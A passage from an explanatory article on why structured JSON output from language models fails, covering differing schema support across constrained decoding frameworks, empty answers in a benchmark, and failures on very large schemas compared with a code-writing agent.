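Open-source software has similar gaps. JSONSchemaBench (2025) tested six constrained decoding frameworks on about 10,000 real schemas. According to the summary in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, their support for schema features varied substantially. A schema that works in one framework may therefore fail in another, or have some of its rules ignored.

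Other rules have no equivalent in JSON Schema, so the developer's own code has to check them. For example, Amit Verma's schemas required the number of facts in a list to match a separate count. None of the answers that reached those checks broke such a rule, but 1,122 answers had already failed for other reasons.

#### Empty answers and very large schemas

All 41 empty answers in Contextual AI's benchmark occurred when the schema was only in the prompt, so faulty constrained decoding can't explain them. They came from the two GPT models and Gemini 3 Pro, and 19 were responses to financial filings with the 369-field schema. None of the six models produced a valid answer for any of those filings, with or without strict schema mode.

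Ferguson and colleagues suspect that the GPT and Gemini models fail silently when a task becomes too complex. Another possibility is that a model uses up its token limit before it writes any visible text. Amit Verma recorded a possible case of this, in which Claude Sonnet 5 used all 4,096 tokens and returned nothing. His log doesn't include the reason the model stopped, so he couldn't confirm the cause.

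Very large schemas still caused some systems to fail in mid-2026. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash, called through an API that enforces the schema, returned nothing for any of the 35 documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields. Codex with GPT-5.5 returned an answer for all 35 and scored 90%, even though some of the tax schemas had more than 1,300 fields. Codex could write and run code to build its answer in a file, so it didn't have to produce the whole object in one constrained response. It cost an average of 28 cents per page across the benchmark, compared with 1 cent for Gemini.
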